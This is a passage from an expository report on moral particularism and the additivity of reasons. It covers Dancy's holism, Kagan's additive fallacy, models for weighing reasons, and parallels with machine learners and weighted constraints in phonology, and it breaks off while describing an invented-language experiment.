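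Examples with defeaters reduce that number, but the verdict alone may not show which kind of defeater applies. The woman misses the appointment both when she stops for the stranger and when she ignores a promise she made under threat. To tell overriding from undercutting, the learner also needs to see, for example, whether she owes an apology, or what she should do when her only reason for staying away is trivial. To learn about reinstatement, it needs cases like the one with the doctor.

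A learner may not need a separate example of every defeater. If Väyrynen is right that one explanation covers both why promises count and what cancels them, a learner that had grasped this explanation could work out that manipulation cancels a promise without having seen a case of it. It could not do so if it had learned only the rule "keep your promises" from examples of kept promises.

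## How context changes what a consideration counts for

A promise made under threat gives no reason for or against keeping it. In other contexts, a fact that normally favours an act can count against it. A consideration's *valence* is whether it counts for or against an act, and its *weight* is how strongly it counts. *Atomists* think that both stay the same in every context, and *holists* think that both can change.

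The philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended holism with many cases. In one, he borrows a book and then discovers that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason that the library's claim outweighs. In another case, the pleasure a torturer takes in cruelty makes what he does worse. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, adds that an act's illegality is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it if the aim is to protest against a law that interferes with private life.

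Dancy also names the ways surrounding facts can affect a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on particularism and generalism uses a joke to explain most of them. The fact that a remark is funny can be a reason to make it, but perhaps only if the audience will appreciate it. The receptive audience is then an *enabler*. If the remark is also offensive, its humour may be no reason to make it. The offensiveness is then a *disabler*, which has the same effect as one of Pollock's undercutting defeaters. An overly sombre mood is an *intensifier*, because it makes the humour a stronger reason than usual. An *attenuator* weakens a reason. For example, the humour might be a weaker reason to tell the joke if everyone had heard it the week before.

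Prudential reasons can change in the same way. Suppose a patient has high blood pressure and two medicines that lower it. Either alone would help her, but together they would lower her blood pressure so far that she would collapse. The fact that the second medicine lowers blood pressure is a reason for her to take it until she has taken the first, and then the same fact is a reason not to.

### The additive fallacy

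Suppose these numbers measure how good each outcome is for the patient:

| | Without the second medicine | With the second medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Without the first medicine | 0 | 2 |
| With the first medicine | 3 | −5 |

An *additive model* adds a fixed contribution for each medicine to a baseline. Here the baseline is 0, the first medicine contributes 3 and the second contributes 2. The model fits three of the four cells exactly, but it predicts 5 for taking both medicines, and the true value is −5.

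The additive model has three adjustable numbers, so it could have fitted any values in the first three cells, and only the fourth cell tests it. The error there comes from an *interaction*, where the effect of one factor depends on the other. The first medicine makes the patient better off by 3 if she has not taken the second, and worse off by 7 if she has.

Moral philosophers often argue as if the weight of one consideration never depended on which others are present. In 1975 James Rachels described two men, Smith and Jones, who each set out to drown a cousin. Smith drowns his cousin, while Jones finds his already drowning and watches without helping. Rachels thought Smith behaves no worse than Jones, although Smith kills and Jones only lets someone die. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and therefore that a doctor who ends a patient's life does not, for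 that reason alone, act worse than one who lets the patient die.

A contrast argument, as Kagan (1988) called it in *The additive fallacy*, compares two cases that differ in a single factor and draws a conclusion about that factor in all cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan's criticism is that the argument depends on the assumption that a factor that matters at all will make a difference in *every* such pair. That assumption in turn depends on the moral status of an act being "the net balance or sum" of what the separate factors contribute.

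Rachels's conclusion follows only if two assumptions both hold. Additivity is the assumption that the factors' contributions are summed, and atomism is the assumption that each factor's contribution is the same in every context.

Suppose that the wrongness of a death equals the strength of the victim's claim to life, doubled if the agent killed him rather than let him die. If an innocent person's claim is 10, killing him scores 20 and letting him die scores 10. Suppose also that a murderous attacker has no such claim while the attack lasts, so killing him in self-defence and letting him die both score 0. Killing doubles the score in both cases, just as "thrice" in SCAN always repeats an action three times. But additivity fails, because the doubling adds 10 to the score for the innocent person and nothing for the attacker. A philosopher who looked only at the attacker would therefore wrongly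 conclude that the difference between killing and letting die never matters.

One could describe the same scores by keeping addition and giving up atomism, so that killing adds 10 when the victim is innocent and nothing when he is an attacker. Either way, comparing two cases that differ in only one factor measures that factor's effect only in those circumstances. Someone who thinks killing is usually worse than letting die could therefore accept Rachels's verdict on Smith and Jones and explain it by something special about them, such as Jones's readiness to kill.

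Kagan's criticism shows that the contrast argument needs a premise that its users rarely defend. It does not show that killing is worse than letting die, or that factors interact in any particular case. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) describes someone who can save a drowning person only by stealing a boat, and says that whether an act is forbidden or required is a function of the factors involved, though such a function need not be a sum.

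Dancy argues that studying each factor alone does not avoid the problem. He compares it to measuring a footballer's contribution to his team's win by asking what would have happened with no other players on the field. He adds that some features are relevant only when another feature is too, so a test of isolated factors would miss them.

### Organic unities

G. E. Moore warned against adding up values in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He called a whole an *organic unity* if its value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. Brown (2020) gives everyday examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity*: tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish, and a knife and fork are much more useful together than either is alone.

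Moore was not a holist in Dancy's sense. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, explains that for Moore the parts keep their values when combined, and the whole has some further value of its own. Moore had to say this because he thought a thing's intrinsic value could not depend on its surroundings. Dancy thinks the parts change in value when combined, so the whole is worth no more than the sum of the values they have within it. For the two medicines, Moore's method gives 3 + 2 − 10, where −10 is the further value that belongs to the combination. Dancy's gives each medicine a new value, and the two new values sum to −5. Both methods give the same total, so the total can't show which is right. Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, bases his argument for his own view on a link between values and reasons.

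Dancy also applies the idea to language. He thinks a competent speaker knows a range of contributions that "and" can make to a sentence, with no core meaning common to all of them. In "John and Mary lifted the boulder", for example, "and" can mean that they lifted it together, rather than joining a claim about John to a claim about Mary. If Dancy is right, premise 1 is doubtful for natural languages, because even ordinary words do not contribute the same thing to every sentence. This doubt would not extend to SCAN, because its designers fixed what its words mean.

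### Are the examples about the wrong reasons?

Roger Crisp objects that Dancy's cases concern reasons that are not ultimate. The real reason to return the book might be that it is hers, not that I borrowed it from her, and if it isn't hers, the borrowing stops mattering. Ross had already distinguished between duties that derive from other duties and duties that do not. In Dancy's illustration, his son Hugh expects to see him in London. This is sometimes a reason to go there and sometimes not, because the expectation matters only when it connects with something more basic, such as a promise. So someone can be a holist about derived reasons and still be an atomist about basic ones.

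Crisp draws his candidates for the basic reasons from the virtues, and holds that being generous, honest or just always counts in an act's favour. Dancy replies that wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that this is no reason to do it when he is sweating from torturing someone. The encyclopedia's entry also describes Rebecca Stangl's mixed view, on which a virtue can count for or against an act depending on the context. Mercy, for example, can make an act worse if it leads someone to miss what justice requires. A vice always counts against an act on this view, because it is a tendency to miss what the virtues aim at.

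Counterexamples are harder to find for some other candidates. Crisp thinks it hard to deny that causing suffering to a creature that cannot reason always counts against an act. The entry defines holism as the claim that every consideration *could* count differently in some case, even if some never do. A consideration that could not vary would refute this strong version, but not what Cullity, in his half of the paper with Holton, calls weak particularism, the view that some considerations vary in valence and others do not. The weak version is easier to defend, and it is enough for premise 2, because "I promised", "it's illegal" and "she would enjoy it" are the sorts of facts people reason with.

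### Redescribing the factors

Atomists can also accept the cases and describe them differently. Brown's main example is a view that he and the philosopher Graham Oddie take from Kant, on which it is better for a virtuous person to be happy, but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. Brown gives the four situations these illustrative values:

| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
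| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 in the first row and subtracts 2 in the second, which looks like a clear case of holism. But Oddie points out that one can replace happiness with desert, meaning whether people get what they deserve. A virtuous person deserves to be happy and a vicious person deserves to be unhappy, so the same four situations form this table:

| | Gets what she deserves | Does not |
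|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 2 | 0 |

Now virtue always adds 4 and desert always adds 2. Nothing about the situations or their values has changed, but the interaction has gone.

This method does not always work. A table is additive only if its two diagonals have the same sum, as in the desert table, where 6 + 0 = 4 + 2. The values for the medicines are 0, 3, 2 and −5. They add up to zero, so each diagonal would also have to add up to zero. No two of the values do, so none of the three ways to arrange the four situations in a table is additive.

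Brown shows that a more permissive kind of redescription always succeeds. For each of the four medicine situations, it assigns a value to *not* being in that situation. Not taking both is worth 5, not taking only the first is worth −3, not taking only the second is worth −2, and not going without medicine is worth 0. If the patient takes both, the last three descriptions are true of her, and their values add up to −3 − 2 + 0 = −5. If she takes only the first, the true descriptions add up to 5 − 2 + 0 = 3. The method also gives the right values for the other two situations, and Brown proves that it works for any finite set of situations, whatever their values. He concludes that additivity, properly defined, places no constraint on how good whole situations are.

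Brown considers the complaint that this is cheating, since one has to know the totals first and work backwards to the parts. He replies that his claim is only that the sums come out right, not that the parts explain the whole. That is a fair reply for his purpose, but it does not help anyone who wants to predict an unseen case. To calculate that not taking both is worth 5, one must already know what happens when the patient takes both. The desert table is more useful, because any three of its cells are enough to predict the fourth. (Claims that a language is compositional face a similar problem of being too easy to satisfy.)

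Some atomists prefer longer reasons with every condition built in, but these have a similar drawback. The encyclopedia's entry mentions the worry that such large reasons would seldom recur in other cases. A learner benefits from knowing what a reason contributes only if that reason comes up again.

### Principles that mention the context

Dancy once thought that holism made moral principles impossible. McKeever and Ridge argue that the two are compatible, because a principle can specify how a consideration depends on context. Their example is Kant, who arguably thought that making someone happy counts in an act's favour when the happiness and the means to it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Whether happiness counts in an act's favour then varies from case to case, just as holists say, but a single principle specifies when it does.

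Schroeder thinks their point is obviously correct. For any consideration, an exceptionless rule could sort all possible cases into those where the consideration counts in favour, counts against or doesn't count. The rule might even be simple. The fact that a pill lowers your blood pressure counts in favour of taking it when your pressure is too high, and against taking it when your pressure is too low.

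Dancy answered that such principles, if there were any, would be "cosmic accidents". But whether they are accidents depends on what explains them. If being good simply *were* being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that pleasure is good only when it is free of malice. Schroeder suspects that Dancy was really arguing against a different thesis, that nothing can be a reason unless something is a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. One can reject that thesis and still believe in exceptionless principles. Schroeder's *Holism, Weight, and Undercutting* (2010) even uses a few simple, general principles to explain why reasons are holistic.

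So holism does not make moral judgement lawless. But the objection that opened this report depends only on the weaker claim that familiar considerations, as people ordinarily describe them, do not make the same contribution in every context. The replies above do not refute that claim, because each either finds a better description or writes the context into the rule. Whether values are context-sensitive therefore depends partly on which features one uses to describe them.

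### A learner that has to find its own features

Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that people could not learn to use a word like "right" unless right acts had something in common. The word might apply to endlessly many acts, so a learner has to pick up a common pattern. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on particularism, Dancy replies that people can learn from prototypes. Someone who has learned what birds are typically like counts a penguin as a bird because it has enough of the typical properties, even though it cannot fly. But even a prototype is made of recurring features, and the learner has to notice the relevant ones.

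In SCAN, the designers chose the features, and a network receives "jump" and "thrice" as separate symbols. A language model trained on text gets words, but no list of the features that matter morally. The features it uses can determine how it generalizes. Suppose a learner knows the values of three of Brown's situations but has never seen a virtuous person who is happy. If it adds contributions from virtue and happiness, it will predict 2 for the missing situation. If it uses virtue and desert, it will predict 6, and with happiness and desert, it will predict −2. All three models are additive and fit everything the learner has seen.

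The number of examples a learner needs also depends on the features it uses. With twenty yes-or-no features, an additive model has 21 numbers to learn, one for each feature and one for the baseline. If any two features can interact, there are 211. If every combination can have its own value, there are 1,048,576, and the learner can't infer the value of one combination from the others. A good set of features keeps the number small by turning interactions into constant contributions, as desert does.

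Desert depends on whether virtue and happiness match, so a learner cannot determine it from either one alone. Neural networks can compute such features in their inner layers, so their design does not rule out the better description. But three cells of the table would not be enough to make a network learn that description, because the two worse descriptions fit those cells equally well.

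## How considerations are weighed into a verdict

A learner that has the right features, and knows which of them count in the case at hand, still has to reach a verdict. When only two considerations conflict, it is enough to know which one defeats the other. For example, the stranger's need outweighs the promise, so the woman should stop. With three considerations, knowing which defeats which may not be enough. In *How Do Reasons Accrue?*, Nair imagines a cinema and a restaurant on the far side of a bridge with a $25 toll. Nair gives the film a strength of 20, the restaurant 15 and the toll 25, so neither the film nor the restaurant is worth the toll alone, but together, at 35, they are.

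Weighing adds a way for reasons on the same side to combine, which philosophers call *accrual*. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) uses *combinatorial function* for the rule that determines which actions are right and which are wrong from the valence and weight of every reason in a situation. Addition is the most familiar candidate.

### Five ways to combine weights

An *additive* rule sums the weights on each side and compares the totals, here 35 for crossing and 25 against.

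An *averaging* rule compares the average weight on each side. The film and the restaurant average 17.5, so the toll outweighs them. Under this rule, adding the restaurant weakens the case for crossing, because the film alone would average 20.

*Lexical priority* works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If saving money has priority over enjoyment, the toll is enough reason not to cross the river, however many good films are showing on the other side.

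A *threshold* rule requires the lead to reach a certain size. If crossing needs a lead of at least 15, a lead of 10 is too small.

With *diminishing marginal weight*, each further reason of the same kind counts for less. If the second pleasure counts for half its full weight, the reasons for crossing add up to 20 + 7.5 = 27.5, which still outweighs the toll.

Suppose the toll's weight always equals its price in dollars. Changing the price then separates all five rules:

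| Rule | $30 | $25 | $20 | $16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | cross | cross | cross | cross |
| Diminishing weight | stay | cross | cross | cross |
| Threshold of 15 | stay | stay | cross | cross |
| Averaging | stay | stay | stay | cross |
| Lexical priority | stay | stay | stay | stay |

At $16, four of the rules give the same verdict, so someone who saw only that verdict could rule out just lexical priority. A learner can judge every easy case correctly and still have a rule that gets the hard cases wrong.

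### When two reasons are weaker than one

The philosopher John Horty describes a case where adding up reasons seems to give the wrong answer. Heat is a reason not to go for a run, and so is rain, but the two together may be a weaker reason than either alone, because rain makes the heat easier to bear. If heat and rain each count 10 against running, addition gives 20 for a hot, wet day, but the right figure might be 6.

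Nair shows that the same thing happens with reasons for belief, where probability theory makes it precise. John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely at the same party. Learning that John will come is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will, and so is learning that Bill will come, but learning both rules it out. Suppose the party has 100 equally likely outcomes: 10 with John alone, 10 with Bill alone, 1 with both and 79 with neither. The probability that exactly one of them comes is 20 percent. It rises to about 91 percent given that John is coming, or given that Bill is, and falls to zero given both.

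Nair's remedy is to restrict addition to *non-derivative* reasons, which Crisp calls ultimate. Heat and rain matter only because of something more basic, such as discomfort, so the case is not a counterexample to the restricted principle.

The restriction also explains a variant of the bridge case. If the film and the only sitting at the restaurant are at the same time, the two reasons to cross together are no stronger than either alone, because nobody can do both. But if someone has promised to see a film and will also enjoy it, those two reasons do add up.

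But the reasons to cross the bridge in the original case are also derivative. The film supports watching the film and the restaurant supports eating there, so they don't both non-derivatively support any single act. The restricted principle therefore avoids the counterexamples but no longer explains the case that made addition attractive. Nair admits this and says a full theory must somehow allow reasons for different acts to accrue.

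### A scale for weights that change

Dancy objects that the balance metaphor is too atomistic, because a kilogram of butter weighs a kilogram whatever else is on the scale. Tucker (2022), in *A Holist Balance Scale*, replies that even physical weight depends on context, since a phone weighs less in space than on Earth. Physical weight is also stable, because an object's weight is settled once the relevant facts about its surroundings are.

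Tucker gives each consideration a *default weight*, which it has apart from any context, and an *embedded weight*, which it has in the situation at hand. Disablers, attenuators and the other modifiers explain any difference between the two. The coerced promise, for example, might have a default weight of 15 and an embedded weight of 0. Tucker adds up only the embedded weights, so a consideration's weight can depend on context, as holism claims, even though the weights are combined by addition.

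One must also avoid counting anything twice. If shooting someone would cause severe pain, then both the pain and the severe pain are reasons not to do it, but the severe pain already includes the pain. Tucker compares this to weighing the top 60 percent of a phone and then the bottom 60 percent. The two weights add up to 120 percent of the phone, so one has to subtract the middle 20 percent, which both include.

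Tucker also accounts for diminishing weight. Suppose that benefiting Bert alone has a weight of 10, as does benefiting Ernie alone, but benefiting both has a weight of only 18. The two benefits don't overlap, and neither derives from anything else, so Nair's restriction does not help. Tucker proposes that each benefit attenuates the other, so that each weighs 9 when both are available, for a total of 18.

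The philosopher Dalia Drai had already objected that such moves are too easy, because any total can be presented as a sum if we may adjust the weights after seeing it. Tucker accepts that we often have to infer weights from verdicts, as physicists infer the behaviour of electrons from what they can observe, but he points out that a modifier posited for one case has consequences for others. Suppose the total is 18 because each additional person takes 1 unit off the weight of everyone else's benefit. With eleven people, each benefit would lose all 10 of its units, and helping all eleven would have no weight. The explanation is therefore plainly wrong, even though it fits the case of Bert and Ernie.

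The reasoning behind a verdict can also be evidence of how considerations are weighed. Tucker imagines that he can save either his wife or two strangers. The marriage might be a further reason to save her, added to the value of her life, or it might amplify the reason her life already gives him. Either could make it permissible to save her, so the verdict alone doesn't show which it does. But if the marriage were a separate reason, he might think that he would save the strangers if he were losing only his wife, but that he would be losing his marriage too. Tucker finds this thought comically awkward and takes that as evidence that the marriage amplifies the reason he already has.

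### Is addition a discovery or a choice?

Schwarz gives another defense of addition in *Is value additive?*. He likes cycling and he likes listening to music, but not both at once, because he also cares about being able to focus on what he is doing. He thinks that whenever values fail to add up, we should expect that we have left out something that matters or described it too coarsely.

Schwarz thinks value really needs *separability*. If swapping one component for another improves one complete state of affairs, the same swap must improve every other. Addition follows from separability given some technical assumptions, one of which is that intermediate values are always available. Robbie, a commenter on his post, suggests that this assumption might fail if the happiness of deserving people always mattered more than that of undeserving people, because the possible values could then form two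 "islands" with a gap between them. Schwarz agrees that it might, but is unsure whether this is a serious problem.

Schwarz calls additivity a "regulative" constraint on how to think about value, rather than a substantive hypothesis. If no decomposition works, one can treat the complete state as the only thing with ultimate value, which makes additivity true but trivial. Like Brown's permissive redescriptions, this approach cannot help predict the value of an unseen state. The constraint is useful when it prompts a search for a missing feature, such as focus, that also explains other cases.

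### One reason or both

Keeling, in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, argues that the additive model fails even when reasons combine quite normally. Suppose you are meeting a secret agent in a pub and know only that she will be wearing a grey trenchcoat and a particular badge. You should believe that a woman there is the agent only if she is wearing both. By contrast, a parent wondering whether a teenage son has smoked marijuana at a party should believe he has if he smells strongly of it, is visibly high, or both.

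Keeling writes the model as a sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where each w is a weight and each x is 1 if the factor is present and −1 if absent. If both weights are 1, the sum is 2 when both factors are present, −2 when neither is, and 0 when only one is. The model gets the agent right and the teenager wrong if a positive verdict requires a sum above zero, and the reverse if zero is enough.

Changing the weights does not help. If the sum must be above zero, the model would need both w₁ − w₂ > 0 and w₂ − w₁ > 0 to get the teenager right. Adding the two inequalities gives 0 > 0, which is impossible. If a sum of zero is enough, the model cannot get the agent right, for a similar reason.

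One repair is to add a constant b to the sum. With b = −1, the sum is positive only when both factors are present, and with b = 1, it is positive when at least one is. Keeling replies that no single constant works for both kinds of case, that nothing in ordinary deliberation seems to correspond to the constant, and that letting the verdict determine which constant applies would be circular. Making the weights imprecise does not solve the problem, and neither does counting an absent factor as 0 instead of −1.

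The argument is strong against the view that a verdict depends only on the balance of the two listed reasons. It is weaker against models that people fit to data. Many decisions have a background cost or risk, such as the toll in the bridge case, and the constant can measure that. Keeling says the theorem does not cover cases where the background considerations are unbalanced.

No weights for heat and rain can produce the verdict that one should run when there is neither or both, but not when there is only one. Adding a constant b does not help, because the case with neither requires b ≥ 0, while the other three cases together require b < 0. Keeling notes that this is a well-known limit in machine learning, though it does not apply to networks with inner layers.

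### Can reasons combine without any pattern?

Some particularists reject every finite formula for combining reasons, including addition. They are also holists, so they believe that context can change both what counts as a reason and how reasons produce a verdict. Berker argues that someone who holds both views can no longer say what a reason is.

He compares this to a strange version of Newton's physics in which the force one particle exerts on another depends on every other particle nearby, and there is no general formula for combining the separate forces into a total. It would then be hard to say what "the force of this particle on that one" means, since we could no longer use it to predict how anything will move.

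Holists deny that a fact that is a reason in one context must be a reason in every context, so they can't define a reason for an act as something that would settle the matter if nothing else were relevant. A fact that fits this definition in one context fits it in all of them, because it would still settle the matter alone. Holists also can't accept that removing a reason for an act always makes the act less right, since removing one fact may change how much other facts weigh or whether they count for or against the act.

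A third answer is that a reason for an act contributes towards its being right. Berker thinks this makes sense only if the combinatorial function is *quasi-additive*, meaning that reasons for an act always raise the total and reasons against it always lower it, though not necessarily by their exact weights. A function that cubes each weight before adding it qualifies, because −3 becomes −27 and still counts against the act, but one that squares each weight does not, because −3 becomes 9. Multiplying the weights also fails, because two reasons against an act, weighted −3 and −2, would give a total of 6 in its favour. Most possible functions are not quasi-additive, and Berker asks how particularists could know that theirs is if they cannot write it down.

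Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists need not know the whole function from reasons to verdicts. Suppose that in some contexts one adds the weights, that in others one doubles the weights of reasons against before adding, and that no finite rule determines which contexts are which. The function then has no finite formula, but reasons for an action still count in its favor and reasons against still count against it. Particularists could also have evidence for quasi-additivity from the cases they have considered so far.

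This reply doesn't work for every patchwork. Berker's example is a function that adds two weights but subtracts 500 whenever the first weight is exactly 10. Each part looks harmless, but raising the first weight from 9 to 10 lowers the total by 499. Lechler accepts that some patchworks fail, but says particularists need not have those in mind.

Dancy says that adding a reason against something can improve the case for it. Lechler illustrates this with a bar where the live band plays badly. When she learns that the band plays folk music, she has a further reason to stay away, because she does not much like folk. But she minds bad playing less in folk music, so the first reason weakens and she is less reluctant to go overall. Suppose the bad playing counts 10 against the bar, but only 4 once she knows the music is folk, and the folk music itself counts 3 against. The total against going falls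 from 10 to 7. The new fact's *direct* effect is still to count against going, and the improvement comes from its *indirect* effect on the other reason.

Lechler's defence shows that particularism is coherent, but it doesn't make unseen cases easier to predict. Someone who knows only that each reason counts in the right direction can tell that adding a reason for an act, with all other weights unchanged, won't count against the act. That isn't enough to predict the verdict when reasons conflict.

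### How people make trade-offs

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) studied how people balance moral values when satisfying one means neglecting another. Their dilemmas concern a war in which bombing civilians would save soldiers' lives. The dilemmas allow intermediate answers, unlike the usual trolley problem, where one either sacrifices someone or does not. The researchers systematically varied how many people had to be sacrificed to save others.

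Many people chose a compromise, sacrificing some civilians to save some of the soldiers. Guzmán and colleagues report that the judgements also satisfied a demanding test of consistency from economics, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preferences. Roughly, the axiom forbids choices that imply a circle of preferences. Suppose that in one war a person spares 30,000 civilians and saves 15,000 soldiers, when she could have spared 20,000 and saved 30,000. In another war she spares 15,000 civilians and saves 30,000 soldiers, when she could have spared 30,000 and saved 20,000. In each war she rejected a better option than the one she chose in the other, so no stable ranking of outcomes can explain both choices.

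The compromises are evidence against addition with fixed weights, which this kind of consistency does not require. If every civilian had one fixed weight and every soldier another, and each civilian death saved the same number of soldiers, the best answer would be to bomb as much as possible or not at all. Intermediate answers would be best only in an exact tie. Diminishing weight explains the compromises more naturally, because if the first soldiers saved count for more than the last, at some point further bombing is no longer worth it. A sum of one term for soldiers and one for civilians can still represent this, as long as each term grows more slowly than the number of lives.

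Guzmán and colleagues propose that people have a cognitive system for making such trade-offs, which evolved because our ancestors often had conflicting responsibilities to others. They argue that neither deliberate reasoning nor a conflict between emotion and reason can explain their results. The evidence that people make these trade-offs consistently does not depend on the evolutionary explanation.

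The wartime dilemmas vary only a few quantities. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2020), in *Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for interactions among many more features. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected millions of judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They trained a neural network to predict the judgements and compared its predictions with those of a simple choice model. Individual answers are noisy, so one wrong prediction may mean little, but a large disagreement between the simple model and a well-trained network suggests that the simple model has missed something. They used these disagreements to find missing interactions and added them to the simple model.

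So the share of human judgements that an additive model predicts correctly depends on which terms it contains. If age and crossing illegally interact, as the two medicines did, the model needs another term for the combination. The model is still a sum with that term, but the weights for age and crossing illegally alone no longer determine its verdict on cases that combine them.

People may also differ in how they combine considerations. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani and colleagues interviewed twenty people about which patient should receive a kidney. The participants weighed the patients' characteristics differently and used different methods to decide, including simplifying rules of thumb. Someone who stops at the first important difference between two patients is following something closer to lexical priority than to a sum. Some participants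 changed their minds, and some lacked confidence in their decisions. A model that averages over all of them could predict the majority's choice quite well without describing how any one of them decides.

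## Whether grammar consists of strict rules

Premise 1 of the objection is that the rules of syntax and arithmetic are strict, with parts that contribute the same thing in every context. This is true of multiplication and of SCAN, but linguists who describe natural languages often use rules that other rules can override.

The general rule for forming the past tense of English verbs is to add "-ed", but the more specific form "went" blocks "goed". Linguists call this principle the *elsewhere condition*. When a specific rule and a general rule could both apply, the specific one takes precedence, and the general one applies everywhere else. Paul Kiparsky discussed the condition in 1973, but the idea goes back to Pāṇini, the ancient Sanskrit grammarian.

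Someone who knows the "-ed" rule and has just learned the verb "go" could reasonably conclude that its past tense is "goed". They would drop that conclusion after learning "went", so the inference was defeasible.

One can also describe the same facts with a strict rule: if the verb is "go", use "went"; if it is "take", use "took"; and so on through the irregular verbs; otherwise add "-ed". Some linguists think that "went" never competes with "goed", because the grammar never builds "goed". This is the objection about hidden conditions again. It is more convincing for verbs than for promises, because the irregular verbs make a finite list that fluent speakers have largely memorized, whereas nobody has a complete list of what can defeat a promise.

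### Constraints that speakers can break

Optimality Theory, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993, makes more use of conflict between constraints. In *Optimality Theory* (2002), they define a well-formed expression as the one that does best on a set of constraints. A form that violates a constraint can still be grammatical (Kager 1999). Prince and Smolensky proposed that all languages share the same constraints and differ only in the ranking.

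Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, illustrates the theory with consonants such as b, d, g and z. These are *voiced*, meaning that the vocal cords vibrate, while p, t, k and s are their voiceless partners. The Russian word for "eye" is "glas", but "of the eye" is "glaza", with a z. Linguists infer that speakers store the word as "glaz" and change the z at the end of a word. Two constraints conflict here. One is against ending a syllable with a voiced consonant of this kind, and the other is against changing the voicing of any stored consonant. In Russian the first ranks higher:

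| Possible pronunciation of "glaz" | No voiced ending | Keep the voicing |
|---|---|---|
| glaz | 1 violation | |
| **glas** | | 1 violation |
| klaz | 1 violation | 1 violation |
| klas | | 2 violations |

To find the winner, one first discards every candidate that violates the higher-ranked constraint more often than another candidate does. That leaves "glas" and "klas", and the second constraint selects "glas". English has the opposite ranking, so "bad" keeps its final d.

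The losing constraint still matters. It is why Russian speakers don't say "klas", and it keeps the z in "glaza", where the z begins a syllable and the constraints don't conflict. Ross similarly thought that an outweighed promise still matters.

However, the ranking as a whole is strict. It assigns the same pronunciation to "glaz" every time, even though each constraint in it can be overridden. Premise 1 can therefore be true of a complete grammar even if it is false of the individual rules in it.

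### Two weak violations against one strong one

Ranking works like lexical priority, in that no number of violations of a lower constraint can outweigh one violation of a higher one. Harmonic Grammar, the predecessor of Optimality Theory, uses numerical weights instead. It gives each candidate a score called its harmony:

H = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + s_K w_K

Each w is the weight of a constraint, and each s is the number of times the candidate violates that constraint, written as a negative number. The candidate with the highest H wins, which in practice is the one closest to zero.

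Pater's main example comes from words that Japanese has borrowed from other languages. Native Japanese words usually contain no more than one voiced consonant of the b, d, g, z kind, and they avoid long voiced consonants. Borrowed words can break either restriction, as "bobu" (Bob) and "webbu" (web) do. "Doggu" (dog) breaks both, and speakers may change it to "dokku". They do not accept the same change in the other two words. Pater gives a weight of 1.5 to keeping the voicing and a weight of 1 to each of the two restrictions:

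| Word | Candidate | What it violates | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | **bobu** | one voiced consonant per word | −1 |
| | bopu | keep the voicing | −1.5 |
| web | **webbu** | no long voiced consonants | −1 |
| | weppu | keep the voicing | −1.5 |
| dog | doggu | both restrictions | −1 − 1 = −2 |
| | **dokku** | keep the voicing | −1.5 |

No ranking of these three constraints gives all three results. A ranking gives "bobu" and "webbu" only if keeping the voicing outranks both restrictions, and then "doggu" wins as well. The sum always gives "dokku", whereas real speakers use both "dokku" and "doggu". Pater points to versions of the theory that allow such variation.

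The arithmetic is the same as in Nair's bridge case, where the film and the restaurant together are worth a toll that neither is worth alone. The two violations in "doggu" can add up in this way because changing one consonant removes both, just as one toll gives access to both pleasures. In an invented word such as "dagbad", two syllables end in a voiced consonant, but removing each violation takes a separate change, so the number of such syllables does not affect the outcome. This is like having the film and the restaurant across different bridges, each with its own toll.

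The case for weights depends on the choice of constraints. Kohei Nishimura, who found the Japanese pattern, kept the ranking and added a constraint against breaking both restrictions in the same word. This constraint is an interaction term, like the one in the example of the two medicines. Pater objects that nobody has explained how a learner would acquire such combined constraints, and that they predict sound systems found in no known language. In *Universal Grammar with Weighted Constraints*, Pater adds that fewer constraints are often enough when they are weighted.

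Harmonic Grammar is less like moral weighing in other respects. A speaker's weights are largely stable, and the theory applies the same ones from word to word. Context still matters somewhat, because the restriction that "bobu" breaks normally holds in native Japanese words. But the difference is between two broad classes of words, whereas a promise can gain or lose weight for any number of reasons.

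Pater also rules out negative weights, because they would let a constraint reward the forms it is supposed to penalize, and "klaz" could then win. A grammatical constraint therefore always counts against the forms it penalizes, unlike pleasure, which counts against an act rather than for it in Dancy's example of the torturer. This makes Harmonic Grammar defeasible but atomist, which is roughly how Ross thought of duties, so it gives little support to using grammar as a model for holism.

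The set of constraints is also small. Optimality Theory normally assumes a finite set, and the Japanese example needs only three. If a linguist knows the constraints and has examples of the correct forms, a standard method called linear programming can find weights that fit all the examples or show that none exist. Someone trying to do the same for moral verdicts would first have to decide which constraints to include.

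### Words that break two rules at once

Real languages are poorly suited to testing whether people add up violations, because words that break two restrictions tend to be rare and people might reject them only for being unfamiliar. A series of experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, used an invented language to avoid this problem.

In the first experiment, students listened to 32 words, such as "potu", "meni" and "nuno", that all followed two rules. The consonants in a word were either all nasal (m, n) or all non-nasal (p, t), and the vowels came from either the pair i, e or the pair u, o. To continue, students had to tell correct words from words that broke one rule. They heard no word that broke both until the final test, which used 48 new words: 24 correct ones such as "pite", 8 that broke the consonant rule ("mite"), 8 that broke the vowel rule ("pito")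 and 8 that broke both ("mito").

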